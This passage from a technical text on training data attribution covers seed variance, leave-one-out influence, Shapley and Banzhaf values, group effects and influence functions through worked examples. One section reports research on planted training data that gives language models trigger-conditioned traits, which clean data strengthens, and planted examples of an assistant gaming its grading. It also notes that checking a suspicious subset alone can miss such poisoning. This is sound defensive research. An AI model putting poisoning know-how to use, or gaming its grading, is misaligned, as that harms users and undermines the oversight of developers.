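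If both runs use the same seed, the example matters only when the starting value lies between −0.01 and 0, which happens for one seed in 200. Its influence is +4 for those seeds and 0 for all others, so the average is +0.02. If the two runs use different seeds, the loss without the example minus the loss with it is +4 about a quarter of the time, −4 about a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who trained one model of each kind with different seeds could easily mistake this very weak proponent for a strong opponent.

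### This model or the average model

With the seed fixed, leave-one-out influence measures how the example affected one particular model, while expected influence averages over many seeds to measure how the example affects the models that the procedure typically produces. Li and colleagues, who study which influence an estimate refers to, define influence as an average over whatever randomness the training procedure contains. Their definition covers both cases, since fixing the seed leaves no randomness to average over.

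Whether to measure an example's influence on one model or its average influence across training runs depends on the purpose. Explaining why a deployed model turned down a loan applicant, as in Black and Fredrikson's example, requires the influence on that model. Someone deciding whether to keep an example for the next training run needs the average, since that run will probably have a different seed. A result for one run may be useless for another, as when Lee and colleagues changed the seed and got an almost unrelated ranking.

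Ilyas and Engstrom show what randomness does to any attempt at prediction. Let f be the loss of a model trained on a given dataset, which varies with the seed, and let f̂ be a method's prediction of that loss. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

where E is the average over seeds. There is no cross term because f̂ is a fixed number and the deviations of f from its own average cancel out. The first part is the reducible error, which disappears if the method predicts the average loss exactly. The second part, the irreducible error, is the variance of the loss between runs, and no method that looks only at the data can lower it. In the one-parameter model the loss is 0 or 4 with nearly equal probability. The best possible prediction is therefore about 2, although no run ever has that loss, and the irreducible error is about 4.

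Fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice reduces the irreducible error to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call the resulting task single-model data attribution, and they designed their method MAGIC for it. Lee and colleagues apply the same principle when they check their scores. They resume training from a saved optimizer state and keep the data in the same order, so the retrained model differs from the original only because of the removed data.

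A perfect method for single models would also give the expected influence, since one could apply it to many seeds and average the results. But one can't work out the influence on a single model from the expected influence alone. For example, knowing that the expected influence is +0.02 isn't enough to identify which seed in 200 the example affects.

The results of single runs can also jump. In a run that starts at −0.005, an example that raises the starting value by 0.004 changes nothing, while one that raises it by 0.006 changes the loss from 4 to 0. No method could predict this jump by measuring the effect of a tiny change and scaling it up. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore limit themselves to smooth training procedures, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Averaging over seeds can make the effect smooth even when single runs are not. In the one-parameter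 model, the share of runs that switch from −1 to 1 grows in exact proportion to the size of the push.

### How much of the variation comes from the seed

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared seed variation with the effect of the data. They chose 300 random halves of the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained 40 networks on each half, with a different seed every time. For each test image they recorded how strongly a network favoured the correct class. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves, a ratio called λ here. They did the same for two language models, with 400 random halves and 20 seeds for each. One predicts text from Wikipedia (WikiText-2) and the other judges whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

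A high λ makes even a perfect method look poor. Suppose that a method's predictions for the different halves have a correlation of ρ with the true average outputs. If the researcher estimates those averages from only R runs each, the measured correlation is

ρ_R = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to a perfect method, one with ρ = 1.

| Task | λ (median test item) | Highest correlation with 1 run | Highest correlation with 5 runs |
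|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Questions (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For the photographs, the seed mattered more than which half of the images the network was trained on. The photograph networks started from random weights and the language models from pretrained ones, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise by estimating the variance between seeds from two or more runs per half. Subtracting it from the total variance leaves the part that the data explains. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-run evaluation with two to five times fewer runs.

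Removing one example is a much smaller change than removing half of the data. If the effects of the 50,000 photographs added up, the variance between random halves would be 50,000 × a² / 4, where a is the typical effect of one photograph. With λ at 3.43, a is about 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds. Measuring such an effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 340,000 runs with the photograph and as many without it. This estimate is rough because effects do not simply add up and some examples matter far more than the typical one. But it explains why nobody finds the influential examples in a large dataset by removing one at a time and retraining once each time.

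### Reusing each training run

Feldman and Zhang wanted the expected influence of every training image on every test image. They measured it on accuracy:

influence of example i on (x, y) = P[model trained on S predicts y for x] − P[model trained on S without i predicts y for x]

Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. Estimating either one from the fraction of successes in R training runs gives a standard error of at most 0.5 / √R, so the number of runs needed grows as 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable standard error. Removing each of n examples in turn multiplies this number by n. With 50,000 examples and a σ of 0.1, this takes 25 runs per example, or 1.25 million in total.

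Their estimator avoids the factor n by using every trained model for every example. It trains many models, each on a random subset of the training data. The estimated influence of a training example is the share of models that get the test image right among those trained with the example, minus the same share among those trained without it. The other examples vary at random in both groups, so their effects tend to cancel out.

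We can do this completely for the four-point line because it has only four subsets of three examples. The earlier leave-one-out table already gives the loss at (4, 8) for each subset. The influence is again the loss without the example minus the loss with it.

| Example | Average loss with it | Average loss without it | Subset estimate | Leave-one-out influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 19.90 | 21.45 | +1.55 | +1.09 |
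| (2, 4) | 18.62 | 25.29 | +6.66 | +4.92 |
| (3, 6) | 15.58 | 34.42 | +18.84 | +14.05 |
| (5, 1.2) | 27.05 | 0 | −27.05 | −20.37 |

The estimator measures how much an example matters in a random subset of the data, which is slightly different from leave-one-out influence. The two agree in sign and in how they rank examples, but differ in size because each example is trained alongside fewer others. Feldman and Zhang used subsets containing 70 percent of the data. Larger subsets would have been closer to the leave-one-out definition, but would have left too few models trained without any given example.

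They prove that with t models, and with p as the smaller of the shares of data included and left out, the mean squared error for each example is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16) / 2

This bound does not depend on the number of examples. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" used 2,000 trained models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and handwritten digits. With p = 0.3, the bound allows a typical error of up to 4.9 percentage points for 2,000 models and 3.5 points for 4,000. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take about 48,000 models. The method can therefore find an example that changes a prediction in 15 percent of runs, but not one that changes it in 1 percent.

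Errors of this size become a problem when searching for the largest influences. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which makes 500 million pairs, and chance alone will produce a high estimate for some of them. Feldman and Zhang kept a pair only if both images were from the same class, the estimated influence was at least 15 points, and the model had memorized the training image. To test this selection, they ran the whole procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 percent of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

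In a stronger test, the researchers retrained without the training images in the selected CIFAR-100 pairs. Average accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 test images in those pairs it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The estimates had clearly identified real effects, but because the experiment removed all the images together, it does not confirm any one pair. The researchers also used the method to find 35 high-influence pairs among the handwritten digits, where others had earlier failed to find individual influential examples.

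Feldman and Zhang tried to speed up the method by taking a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but did not work. Only 38 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect.

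### What an average can hide

Expected influence compares the average output of training runs that include the example with the average of runs that leave it out. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the full distributions of outputs across seeds, and they call the difference distributional influence. It can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or a distance that responds to both. One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, calculated by sorting the outputs of each set of runs, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

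In one demonstration, small networks learn a curve from artificial data, and influence is measured on their output at one chosen input. Removing one training point, x₃₀, shifts the average output more than removing any other. Removing another, x₃₁, shifts the average only modestly but makes the outputs vary much more between runs. By the Wasserstein distance, x₃₁ is the most influential point. It seems to keep the outputs of different runs close to each other, and a ranking by average effect would underrate it.

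The researchers also searched for handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot but the mean very little. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes. Such a search could help make training results more repeatable. Changes in variance are difficult to predict, though. In a wider comparison, every estimation method fell short except the one that follows an example's effect through every training step.

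How much averaging obscures an example's influence depends on the quality measure. Suppose the outputs across training runs form a bell curve centred on the target, and removing an example widens the standard deviation from 1 to 2. The average output does not change, but the average squared error rises from 1 to 4, because it equals the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the target. The example would therefore be a strong proponent when measured by expected influence on the loss, even though its expected influence on the output would be zero.

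Two examples can also have the same expected influence on the same measure even when a developer should treat them differently. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) compares two suspicious training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and does nothing in the others, so the average gain is also 0.1 points. A developer who plans a single run should remove the first example, because removing the second will probably have no effect. A developer who trains 20 models and keeps the best should remove the second, because there is an 88 percent chance that at least one model will gain the full point.

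### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues define a training example's influence by how easily someone can tell from the results whether it was left out of training. One person flips a coin to decide whether to leave the example out, trains a model and reports its loss on the test point. A tester who knows how the loss varies between seeds with and without the example then guesses whether the model was trained on it. If the tester can do no better than chance, the example has no influence on that loss.

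The tester can declare the example missing when it was present (a false alarm, with probability α) or fail to notice that it was absent (a miss, with probability β). A tester who declares the example missing more readily has more false alarms and fewer misses, so fully describing the example's influence requires a curve that gives the lowest possible β for every α.

Such curves can cross. We can apply the test to the two suspicious examples above, assuming that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

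| False alarms allowed | Removals of the steady example detected | Removals of the erratic example detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 36.6% | 28.0% |

Which example is more influential depends on how strict the tester is. A strict tester more often notices that the erratic example is missing, because its occasional 1-point gain stands out from the noise, while a lenient tester more often notices that the steady one is missing.

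Panda and colleagues restore a single ranking with an argument like the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Training consists of many similar steps, and they prove that the combined curve for such a process approaches the one for telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1. One number, the distance μ between the centres, then describes the whole curve:

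μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the tester detects 26 percent of removals when μ is 1 and 91 percent when μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, but a privacy guarantee covers every possible dataset, whereas μ describes one example in one dataset.

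The argument assumes that training has many nearly identical steps and that the tester can see the result of each one. The final loss alone need not follow a bell curve. In the one-parameter model, it takes only two values, however many steps training has. The ranking by μ also depends on excluding the erratic example, which is the case that motivated the definition.

Detectability is also different from importance. If an example shifts the average loss by δ, and the loss has a standard deviation of s across seeds, then μ is δ/s. An effect too small to matter can therefore have a large μ if training has almost no noise. The typical CIFAR-10 photograph in the rough calculation above would have a μ of about 0.005, so a tester who accepts 5 percent false alarms would detect 5.05 percent of removals.

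Computing μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without each example, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run. They were concerned that existing single-run scores depend too much on the order of the data, so they trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of a 1. Three standard scoring methods gave the first of these images a high influence when the network saw it early and a much lower one when the network saw it later. This is probably because the network learns what a 1 looks like from the first one it sees, so the next one adds less. Across several seeds, the f-INE scores were much more consistent.

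Consistency is desirable in an estimate of expected influence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is correct, since a score that ignored the model would be perfectly consistent. The changing scores may have been correct in one sense. If the image really had more effect on the run in which it came early, a high score for that run and a low one for the other would both be right as measures of single-model influence and wrong only as measures of the average.

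### Whether removing one example leaves a signal

In some kinds of training, researchers have largely stopped testing the effect of removing a single example. *RL-IF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from records of its own attempts. Removing one record often has a negligible effect on the final behaviour, while chance events in the environment make retrained models differ considerably. The study therefore also removes random sets of 4,096 records.

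Researchers have also found that influence scores do not predict the result of removing one example from a neural network's training data. Some blame the scores, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise can explain the failure. In their concrete experiment, the predicted outputs had almost no correlation with those of individual retrained models. The correlation rose as they averaged the outputs over more seeds, approaching 90 percent with hundreds of seeds. The runs with and without an example used unrelated seeds, so the agreement did not depend on matching the randomness between them.

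Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can greatly reduce the number of runs such a test needs. In the one-parameter model, measuring the expected influence of +0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 80,000 pairs of runs with independent seeds, but about 800 with shared seeds. This reduction depends on the two runs in a pair staying close together, so sharing a seed doesn't help if removing an example disturbs training as much as a new seed would.

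Li, Le and colleagues used shared seeds to test their method LoRIF on the language model GPT2-small. They chose 50 passages at random from a training set of 1,024 Wikipedia passages before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the models had the same starting parameters and trained on the same batches, except that the batch with the missing passage had seven passages instead of eight. No other passage moved, which avoids the change of order that can spoil leave-one-out experiments.

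They measured the loss on 487 test passages and averaged each removal's effect over the 50 seeds. For each passage, they compared the measured ranking of the 50 removals with the predicted ranking. The average Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for the older method LoGRA.

The correlation is good evidence that removing a single passage has a real average effect on the model and that gradient-based scores partly predict it, because the predictions should not have correlated with pure noise. The researchers picked the 50 passages at random, so the finding isn't limited to a few extreme cases. But each passage was one of only 1,024, and a single passage would usually have a much smaller effect in a normal training corpus.

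It is less clear why the correlation was not higher. The scores may be inaccurate, or 50 seeds may be too few to remove the noise from the measured effects. Comparing the effects measured in two groups of 25 seeds would help separate these explanations. If the measurements proved unreliable, the true agreement would be higher than 0.40. The reported margin of error, about ±0.01, covers only the choice of test passages. All 487 correlations use the same 50 removals, so a different 50 might change the average by more than 0.01.

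A correlation of 0.40 also gives little information about any one passage. It combines weak evidence from thousands of pairs, each consisting of a removed passage and a test passage, so it can be clearly above zero even if the effect in almost every pair is too uncertain to establish. It can therefore be compatible with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested each pair separately and rarely found a consistent effect.

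## Duplicates, groups and the rest of the training set

Averaging over seeds removes one source of variation in an example's influence, but the influence still depends on the other examples. In the four-point set, as shown earlier, the influence of (3, 6) on the loss at (4, 8) falls from +14.05 to 0 without the outlier. If the set contains (3, 6) twice, removing one copy raises the loss from 13.44 to 20.37, so each copy has an influence of +6.92, about half that of the single example. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, note that in general an example loses value when similar examples join the training set.

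### Two identical cats

Duplicates can reduce an example's influence to zero. For example, a classifier gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. Its training set holds two identical pictures of a cat, which closely resemble the test picture, and a picture of a dog, which resembles it less. The classifier correctly answers "cat". The loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Removing either cat leaves the other as the nearest picture, so the answer stays the same and each cat has a leave-one-out influence of 0, the same as the dog. Removing both cats changes the answer to "dog" and raises the loss to 1.

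Removing either cat alone leaves the answer unchanged, but the two cats together are the reason for it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A standard example is two marksmen whose bullets hit the same victim at the same moment. The victim would have died without either one of the shots, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither marksman killed anyone. A common reply is to relax the test and count something as a cause if it would have made a difference after some change to the other causes. Cat A passes this test because removing it changes the answer once cat B is gone. The dog fails it, at least if a classifier with no data counts as wrong.

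An influence of zero therefore means that the example is redundant given the rest of the data. The model may still have learned from it, and a zero score doesn't justify deleting every zero-scoring example at once, which here would remove all three pictures. Testing whether a model depends on the content of a document requires removing the near-copies as well.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated training examples as the players. If v(S) is the quality of a model trained on the subset S, the value of example i is

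φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), summed over all subsets S without i

C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula averages the gain from adding i over all subsets of each size, then averages those results across the sizes.

In the picture example, v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no data. Adding cat A to the empty set raises v by 1. Adding it to one other picture raises v by 1/2 on average (1 if that picture is the dog, 0 if it is cat B), and adding it to both leaves v unchanged. Cat A's value is the mean of 1, 1/2 and 0, which is 1/2. Cat B has the same value, and the dog's is 0. These values depend slightly on the score assigned to no data. If an untrained classifier guesses and scores 1/2, they become 1/3 for each cat and −1/6 for the dog.

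The usual justification for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four axioms, which *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes. An example that never changes the quality gets zero (null player). Two examples with the same effect on every subset get equal values (symmetry). If quality measures are added together, an example's values for them add up too (linearity). The values of all the examples add up to the quality of the full model (efficiency). Ghorbani and Zou wrote that leave-one-out fails their conditions for a fair value, but they listed only the first three axioms, and leave-one-out satisfies all of those. It fails efficiency, since the three pictures have a total influence of 0 and the model has a quality of 1. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), researchers have questioned both efficiency and linearity, while many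 regard the other two as essential. Efficiency is unnecessary for ranking examples, since a ranking doesn't depend on the total of the values.

An exact calculation requires training a model on each of the 2^n subsets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate it by adding the examples in random order, retraining after each addition, and stopping once further examples barely change the score. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that this approximation takes around n² trainings, or a million for 1,000 examples. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the exact calculation only requires sorting the examples by distance and working inwards from the farthest. Using the approximate values, Ghorbani and Zou checked training examples from the lowest value upwards and found the mislabelled ones sooner than with leave-one-out scores. On two of three models, leave-one-out scores did about as well as random checking.

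A more basic objection is that the Shapley value averages over datasets that nobody would train on. For the four-point line, with an untrained slope of 0 standing in for no data, the values are:

| Example | Leave-one-out influence | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1.09 | +16.91 |
| (2, 4) | +4.92 | +19.69 |
| (3, 6) | +14.05 | +24.40 |
| (5, 1.2) | −20.37 | −17.37 |

One comparison, between a line trained only on (1, 2) and an untrained line, contributes 16 of that example's 16.91. It shows that (1, 2) is good data, but gives no information about the model trained on all four examples. *Beta Shapley* (2021) describes an advantage of giving every subset size equal weight, which is that the value then captures effects that appear only in small sets. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the Beta Shapley method goes beyond equal weighting and favours small subsets, where training noise matters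 less. This makes sense for judging whether data is worth having, but when the aim is to explain what an example did to an existing model, it gives more weight to models trained on fewer examples than that one.

The values are also specific to one dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) points out that adding a single example would, in principle, require recalculating every value, and proposes averaging each example's value over datasets drawn from the same source.

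Splitting credit equally between copies also rewards copying. If the owner of cat B adds another copy, each of the three cats gets 1/3 of the credit, so the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the data contains nothing new. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that a company could claim half the value of other people's data by duplicating the whole dataset.

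### The Banzhaf value and noisy training

The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset instead of every subset size:

φ_i = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S without i

For the three pictures, the Banzhaf values are also 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With a third identical cat, the Shapley value of each cat is 1/3 and the Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values no longer add up to 1. Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value in effect measures how much an example matters in a random half of the data. Feldman and Zhang's estimator measured something similar using random subsets with 70 percent of the data.

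Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value because it withstands noise. They define a safety margin as the smallest total disturbance of the scores v(S) that can reverse the order of two clearly different examples. If the examples differ by at least τ on average at every subset size, the margin is τ for leave-one-out and τ · 2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf margin is the largest possible for any value that satisfies the axioms other than efficiency. Leave-one-out depends on the difference between two scores, so noise in either one directly changes the result. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight over so many scores that noise in any one of them has little effect.

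Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 photographs in five runs with different seeds and compared the rankings. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Stable rankings are not always more useful. In their test of finding wrong labels, the Banzhaf value did best on 6 of 13 datasets, but the Shapley value did much better on some of the others.

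### When a group matters more than its members

The group influence of a set G is the loss on the test point after training without G, minus the loss after training with it. With two copies of (3, 6) in the data, each has an influence of +6.92, which adds up to +13.84, but removing both raises the loss by 20.97. The least-squares formula shows why. If G consists of k identical examples, each with leverage h and residual r, then

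θ − θ_−G = k x r / (Σx² (1 − k h))

Without the bracket, the shift would be proportional to k. The bracket shrinks as k grows because fewer examples remain to constrain the line. Here h is 9/48, and removing both copies moves the slope 2.6 times as far as removing one.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a similar formula for simple classifiers and tested how well summed individual scores predict the effect of removing a group. The scores were influence-function estimates, not exact leave-one-out results. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, mostly of related examples, ranging from 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, and retrained a logistic regression model without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups almost correctly, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually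 understated the size of the effect. Groups of opponents were the exception. A likely reason is that removing opponents can lower the loss only to zero, while a sum has no such limit.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed artificial data on which the sum and a close approximation of the true effect had opposite signs, so the agreement must depend on something about real datasets. They left open whether the agreement extends to neural networks. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, they also found that the number of examples a worker had contributed did not predict that worker's influence.

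A group's influence is less than the sum of its members' influences when each member's effect depends on the others being present. The two cats were redundant when only the nearest picture counted. Suppose instead that the classifier takes a majority vote among the three nearest pictures, and that the two cats are nearest, followed by three dogs. The vote is two to one for "cat". Removing either cat brings in another dog and changes the answer, so each cat has an influence of 1. Removing both cats changes the answer in the same way, so the group's influence is also 1, less than the sum of 2.

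These comparisons reverse when examples are added instead of removed. If the original classifier starts with only the dog, adding either cat gains 1, and adding both also gains only 1. The pair's effect is now less than the sum of its members' effects, rather than more. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to groups. It is based on additions, so it is negative for redundant examples like these.

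### The smallest set that flips a prediction

The pair of cats is the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes the original classifier's answer. The size of such a set is a natural measure of how firmly the data supports a prediction, and its members are a natural explanation of that prediction. The analysis of small loans in Bosnia described earlier was a search for such a set.

Finding the smallest set with certainty is rarely practical. A training set of 50,000 examples has about 2.6 × 10²¹ subsets of five, and testing each one would require retraining the model. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call the related problem of finding the most influential set of a given size intractable in general. The usual shortcut is to score the examples separately and remove those with the highest scores. This ignores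 interactions between examples, so it can select near-copies when other examples would add more. With exact leave-one-out scores, it can also make the opposite mistake and overlook duplicates, as with the two cats, which both score 0.

Tailor and colleagues build the set one example at a time, choosing each for how much it reduces a simplified model's uncertainty about the test point, given the examples already chosen. A near-copy of an earlier choice therefore adds little. Their score measures uncertainty rather than loss and does not separate proponents from opponents. With any method, if a set flips the prediction after retraining, the smallest such set can be no larger, but a failed search doesn't prove that the prediction is secure.

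### Examples that teach little on their own

Redundant examples hide each other's influence. Examples can also have almost no effect until others are added. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*, using planted examples meant to give a model a trait that appears only when a prompt contains a certain cue, known as a trigger.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. They trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the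 name, and never when it did not. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture took, still produced no German.

The effect also appeared when the planted examples did not come from another model. The table compares training on the planted data alone with training on the same data plus clean examples.

| Task | Trait, when the trigger is present | Planted data alone | With clean examples |
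|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Naming birds | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Classifying digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean examples have to resemble the planted ones. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0. Adding correctly labelled digits of other classes to the digit data lowered the error rate to 6.2 percent instead of raising it. In another test, the planted examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that told it to. When the model was trained only on these examples, 6.7 percent of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 15.7 percent when it was trained on a mixture of the same total size.

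Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the planted data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can link the trait to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the parameters, but ordinary questions do not involve that task and the trait stays hidden. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the trait, between 0 and 1, is

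L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, q is how closely the clean task matches the planted one, and a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 planted examples give 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula does not cover everything. One of the models learned the trait from about 50,000 planted lists with no clean data at all.

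This result goes further than that of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data hardly dilutes planted data, because here the clean data strengthens the effect. It also makes it hard to divide credit for the effect between the two sets. Removing either the planted lists or the clean lists lowers the rate of German answers from 72 percent to 0, so each set accounts for the whole effect when measured by removal. The Shapley value would give each set 36 percentage points, even though the clean lists aren't faulty. A safety check that trains a model on a suspicious subset alone could find nothing wrong with that subset. The evidence comes mostly from light fine-tuning of two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test training from scratch.

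### Adding up individual scores

Many attribution methods nevertheless assume that the effects of examples add up. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that, for each test point, every training example has one number, and the effect of removing any subset is approximately the sum of its members' numbers. No such numbers exist for the two cats, because both would have to be 0 to match the effect of removing either cat alone, but they would have to add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both. Dagli and colleagues consider the assumption sound for ordinary training, but expect it may fail under extreme shifts in the data or when memorization is involved.

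The assumption is useful because it lets a method work out individual scores from measurements on groups. STRIDE imitates the effect of training on many random subsets by adjusting a trained model's internal activity, then looks for a small set of influential examples that accounts for the results. This can work with far fewer subsets than examples if only a few examples matter for each prediction. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses a similar idea to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values.

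For models trained from scratch, STRIDE typically gave a non-zero score to only 53 to 56 training examples per test text, out of about 11.4 million in the largest case. For fine-tuned models, it gave non-zero scores to between 32 and 40 percent of the training examples. The small numbers are weak evidence that influence is this concentrated, because the method penalises non-zero scores, which pushes most of them to zero. Predictions for whole subsets based on these scores also had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the measured effects, although the other methods compared did worse.

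### When a learner collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, removing an example may change the rest of the training set, because what a model has learned affects the data it collects next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of an early observation in such cases. One is to replay the recorded later data to a learner that ignored the observation. The other is to let that learner act and collect new data.

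The two can even differ in sign. Suppose slot machine A always pays 8 coins and B always pays 13. A learner starts with estimates of 4 for A and 5 for B, and after each play it moves that machine's estimate halfway towards the payout. It chooses its first machine at random, then plays whichever has the higher estimate. Its first play is on A, which raises the estimate for A to 6, so it plays A again and ends with estimates of 7 and 5, a total error of 9.

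If the learner ignores the first payout but still plays A second, the estimates end at 6 and 5 and the error is 10. By this measure the first payout was a proponent, with an influence of +1, because it improved the estimate for A. But a learner that ignored it would have played B next. The estimates would then have ended at 4 and 9, with an error of 8. By that measure the same payout was an opponent, with an influence of −1, because it kept the learner away from B.

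Rege proves that replaying recorded data cannot, in general, reveal the second kind of effect, even with a replay for every possible continuation. The records are enough if the learner affects later data only through its choice of action, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original learner had some chance of making every choice the altered one might make.

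## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

For most models, measuring an example's effect exactly takes at least one more training run, and often hundreds, so most practical methods estimate it from a model that has already been trained. The best known is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to machine learning. It gives the rate at which the model changes as one example's weight is slightly reduced. Multiplying that rate by the example's full weight estimates the effect of removing it.

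### From a tiny change to full removal

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ be the parameters that minimise it. If we reduce the weight of example z_i by a small amount ε, training minimises

R(θ) − ε L(z_i; θ)

With ε = 1/n, the example's term disappears from the average, so this value stands for removal. Call the new minimum θ_ε. The gradient at a minimum is zero:

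∇R(θ_ε) − ε ∇L(z_i; θ_ε) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative is zero too. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ_ε/dε − g_i = 0, and therefore dθ_ε/dε = H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the example's loss at the trained parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction away from the minimum. Removing one example can shift the parameters further in a nearly flat direction than in a steeply curved one. Where the curvature is high, even a small move would raise the loss on the other examples a lot, so the parameters hardly shift. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

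The test loss changes at the rate of the parameter response times the test gradient g_te. Following that rate in a straight line to ε = 1/n gives the estimate

I(z_i, z_te) ≈ (1/n) g_teᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

As before, a positive value marks a proponent.

### The outlier again

On the four-point line, the outlier's gradient at the fitted slope is 2 × 5 × 3.159 = 31.59. The curvatures of the four examples, 2x² each, add up to 78, which is n times H. The estimated shift in the slope is 31.59 / 78 = 0.405, while the true shift is 1.128. The gradient of the test loss at (4, 8) is 2 × 4 × (−4.513) = −36.10, so the estimated influence is −36.10 × 0.405 = −14.6. The true influence is −20.4.

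| Example | Estimated influence | True influence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1.04 | +1.09 |
| (2, 4) | +4.18 | +4.92 |
| (3, 6) | +9.40 | +14.05 |
| (5, 1.2) | −14.62 | −20.37 |

The estimates all have the right sign and are in the right order. They add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at any minimum of the training loss.

The sizes are wrong for two reasons. First, the influence function captures only 36 percent of the shift in the slope. The exact shift is the estimated shift divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. As the outlier loses weight, Σx² falls from 39 to 14 and the slope becomes more sensitive to further reductions, but the influence function uses 39 throughout. Second, the formula treats the test loss as linear, although the loss flattens as the prediction approaches the target. When a squared error falls to zero, as it does here, the linear approximation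 overstates the fall by a factor of two. The estimate of −14.6 is the true influence multiplied by 0.359 and by 2.

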